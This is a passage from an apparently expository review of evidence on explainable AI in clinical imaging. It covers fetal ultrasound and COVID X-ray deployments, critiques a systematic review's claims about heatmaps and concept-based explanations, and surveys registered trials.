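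Wong and colleagues had already tried the same type of model live at Rigshospitalet, a hospital in Copenhagen, where six medical students scanned two pregnant volunteers. Two students saw which anatomical landmarks were visible or missing, two saw only whether the view was right or nearly right, and two had no help. One student with the full explanations found them helpful and the other was neutral. Two of the four students without full explanations said it was hard to tell what a view still lacked.

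All four students who used the program ended up moving the probe around blindly until the program signalled a standard plane. They also wanted it to respond faster, since it took over a second to process each video frame. Three of them asked for directions on where to move the probe, which a list of missing landmarks does not provide. Interviews with so few people can uncover a problem like this but cannot show whether the explanations made the scans better.

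### A heatmap in the emergency department

In spring 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, doctors at two emergency departments in Southern California could view a coloured overlay beside a patient's chest X-ray. Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, surveyed 45 of these doctors during their shifts and collected answers about 202 X-rays. For 41 of the X-rays (20%), the doctor said the overlay had contributed to a decision. Doctors could name more than one kind of decision:

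| Decision the overlay contributed to | Answers |
|---|---|
| Treatment plan | 12 |
| Diagnostic tests | 11 |
| Length of stay in the department | 11 |
| Final diagnosis | 6 |
| Admission or discharge | 4 |
| Other | 9 |

Several doctors said they had ordered a coronavirus test because of the overlay and that the result was positive.

In their 2026 review, Ud Din and colleagues write that the doctors in this study saw Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses, and they use this as their main real-world evidence against heatmaps. Neither statement matches the original paper. Carlile and colleagues did not compare diagnoses with and without the overlay, so their study cannot show whether diagnoses changed. In six answers, respondents said the overlay had contributed to a diagnosis.

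The overlay displayed the network's estimate of the probability of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) at each pixel. It was therefore the network's prediction, not an explanation of that prediction such as a Grad-CAM map. The study shows how doctors received one AI tool in a crisis, but it provides little evidence on whether explanations help.

Even the 20% is a rough figure. Doctors could decline the survey, and those who answered may have been unusually keen on the tool or unusually critical of it. Doctors may also credit the overlay for tests they would have ordered anyway, or may not notice when it influenced them.

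### Judged useful, or changed a decision

The 75% from Denmark and the 20% from California measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether doctors prefer concepts to heatmaps. The Danish clinicians rated explanations without having to decide anything, whereas the emergency doctors reported whether an overlay had affected the care of a patient they were treating. If the Danish team had asked how often an explanation led a clinician to take a new image, the answer might have been far below 75%.

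An explanation can be useful without changing a decision. In the live test in Copenhagen, an experienced obstetrician took screenshots during the scan, then reviewed them with the model's explanations and picked the best screenshots for the report. The obstetrician used the tool mainly to confirm a judgement already made. This may save time or prevent an occasional mistake, but a study that counted changed decisions would mostly find no effect.

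A changed decision may also be worse. Ud Din and colleagues report that when 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours with an AI's help, 31% of the changes prompted by the heatmaps were wrong. A hospital therefore needs to know how many decisions changed for the better and how many for the worse.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with explanations that compared the image with typical examples. The prediction cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. The explanations reduced it further, to 14.3 days, but this additional gain was not statistically significant. With so few clinicians, however, the study could easily have missed a real improvement of a few days.

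Larger studies can measure the quality of work in routine care as well as opinions. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* describes an AI system that checks scan quality in 34 hospitals in the Chinese province of Guizhou. Over 36 months, the share of first-trimester examinations that met the full standard rose from 39.5% to 82.1%. Other changes in the hospitals may have contributed, and nobody has yet linked the better images to healthier births. The figures also cover the whole system, so they do not show what an explanation adds.

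### What the systematic review counts

Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 37 tested attribution methods such as heatmaps, 11 tested example-based explanations such as similar cases, and six tested concept-based explanations. The reviewers rated eight studies as having a low risk of bias, and only one of these, the fetal ultrasound study, tested concept-based explanations.

That rating reflects how well a team carried out its study and how many people took part, not whether the study measured something important for patients. The fetal ultrasound study is good evidence that clinicians considered the explanations useful, but it doesn't show that they made better decisions.

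The reviewers also counted how many studies reported a positive effect on each outcome. The table covers only studies that measured the outcome explicitly, for example with a rating scale or a diagnostic test.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
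| Practical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Study results are most favorable for usefulness and least favorable for safety. A hospital that relied only on clinicians' ratings would probably overestimate an explanation's benefits and miss some of its dangers. In one of the studies with negative safety results, ten clinicians followed the AI in 86% of cases, even when the researchers had deliberately chosen cases that it got wrong.

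The row for diagnostic decisions looks better than it should because the reviewers cite the neurosurgeons' improvement among the positive results, although it came almost entirely from the AI's prediction and not from the heatmap. A count like this also gives a study with three clinicians the same weight as one with 97. The reviewers could not combine the results statistically because the studies differed too much in tasks and measures.

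The review covers 51 studies, but its risk-of-bias ratings and its study designs each add up to 52. It also reports 861 clinicians in total, but 118 of them, about one in seven, took part in a study of explanations for people without medical expertise. These discrepancies do not change the overall picture, but they are a reason not to rely on any single count.

### Does the review support concept-based explanations?

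Ud Din and colleagues conclude that example-based and concept-based explanations show potential, but that the lack of controlled comparisons limits conclusions about which method is better. Elsewhere in the paper, they make the stronger claim that these approaches have a "more robust impact" on clinical decisions and support good judgement without making doctors complacent.

The cautious claim is reasonable, but there is little evidence for the bolder one. The section on concept-based explanations discusses results from only three of the six studies. The fetal ultrasound study did not measure decisions. The prostate study was small and did not directly compare concepts with heatmaps.

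In the remaining study, Storås and colleagues sent a questionnaire to five gastroenterologists. In the published answers, only one of the five clearly preferred concept-based explanations to gradient-based ones such as Grad-CAM, although the review says that these doctors explicitly preferred them. Storås and colleagues concluded that the explanations were not fully ready to give doctors useful information in the clinic.

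The reviewers cite the fetal ultrasound study and this questionnaire for the claim about complacency, but their table of outcomes lists neither among the studies that addressed safety. The lung nodule study did address safety, and its explanations also raised confidence in wrong predictions. The reviewers discuss this study under attribution methods, so in their argument it counts as evidence against heatmaps instead of concepts. Though very small, it is the only one of the six explicit safety tests that the reviewers describe as using concepts.

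Both positive safety results came from a group led by Federico Cabitza that changed how the AI presents its advice. In one study, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap added to the AI's answer, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and made their trust depend more on whether the AI was right.

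ExAID's "despite" phrases partly resemble the second design, so they are worth testing with doctors. However, Cabitza's group deliberately presented contrasting arguments, whereas ExAID mentions contrary evidence only if it detects a concept with a negative derivative. If the diagnosis is wrong and ExAID detects no such concept, the doctor would see only supporting evidence.

The review's best-designed experiment does not support concept-based explanations either. It is the only one in which the researchers randomly assigned participants to different explanations and calculated in advance how many participants they needed. Its 118 participants had no medical expertise. It compared two kinds of heatmap with counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. Participants understood the counterfactual images better and trusted them more.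 The experiment did not test whether dermatologists would make better decisions after reading a sentence about streaks.

The review missed two much larger melanoma studies. Including them would considerably strengthen the evidence on concepts, but the evidence would still be inconclusive. Only the later study, by Chanda and colleagues, found a significant gain in accuracy, and part of that gain may be due to practice.

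### Products and registered trials

Neither system that doctors used with patients was a cleared product. The X-ray overlays in California carried the label "for investigational use only", and the Danish authorities exempted the fetal ultrasound system in Copenhagen from formal approval. Ud Din and colleagues name no cleared product that shows concept-based text, but they reviewed published studies rather than products on the market, so such a product could still exist.

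In fetal ultrasound and dermoscopy, no known registered trial tests sentences built from a classifier's concept scores. The closest is *Human-AI Collaborative Intelligence for Improving Fetal Flow Management*, listed by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, in which 92 clinicians at four university hospitals assess images of blood flow in the umbilical cord and the fetal brain. Half receive feedback from an explainable AI and the rest get none. Two specialists then review the answers, so the trial measures performance and not just opinions.

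But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the explanations, because any improvement among the clinicians with feedback may come from the AI's suggestions alone. A third group given the suggestions without explanations would separate the two effects. The clinicians also work on 40 stored images each, so even a clear result might not hold during a live scan. According to BiotechHunter's entry, the trial began in April 2024 and was due to finish in December 2025, but it is still listed as recruiting.

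Two newer trials address other questions. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Fetal Growth Estimates*, which Rigshospitalet planned to start in June 2026 with 308 participants, tests the effect of information about an AI's performance. The Dutch clinicians wanted similar information about a model, but the trial does not involve reasons for individual predictions. A British trial, ISRCTN's *Fetal ultrasound randomised trial of AI-assisted workflow for anomaly detection* (2026), is recruiting to test AI help in pregnancy scans. It is registered as an "explanatory" trial, which means that it studies whether something works under controlled conditions, not that it tests explanations of the AI's output.

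BioRN (2025) reported that follow-up studies to the melanoma eye-tracking experiment were planned in real clinics, to examine long-term effects on workload and diagnostic quality. These studies could show whether dermatologists still read the explanations after several months and whether they remove fewer harmless moles.
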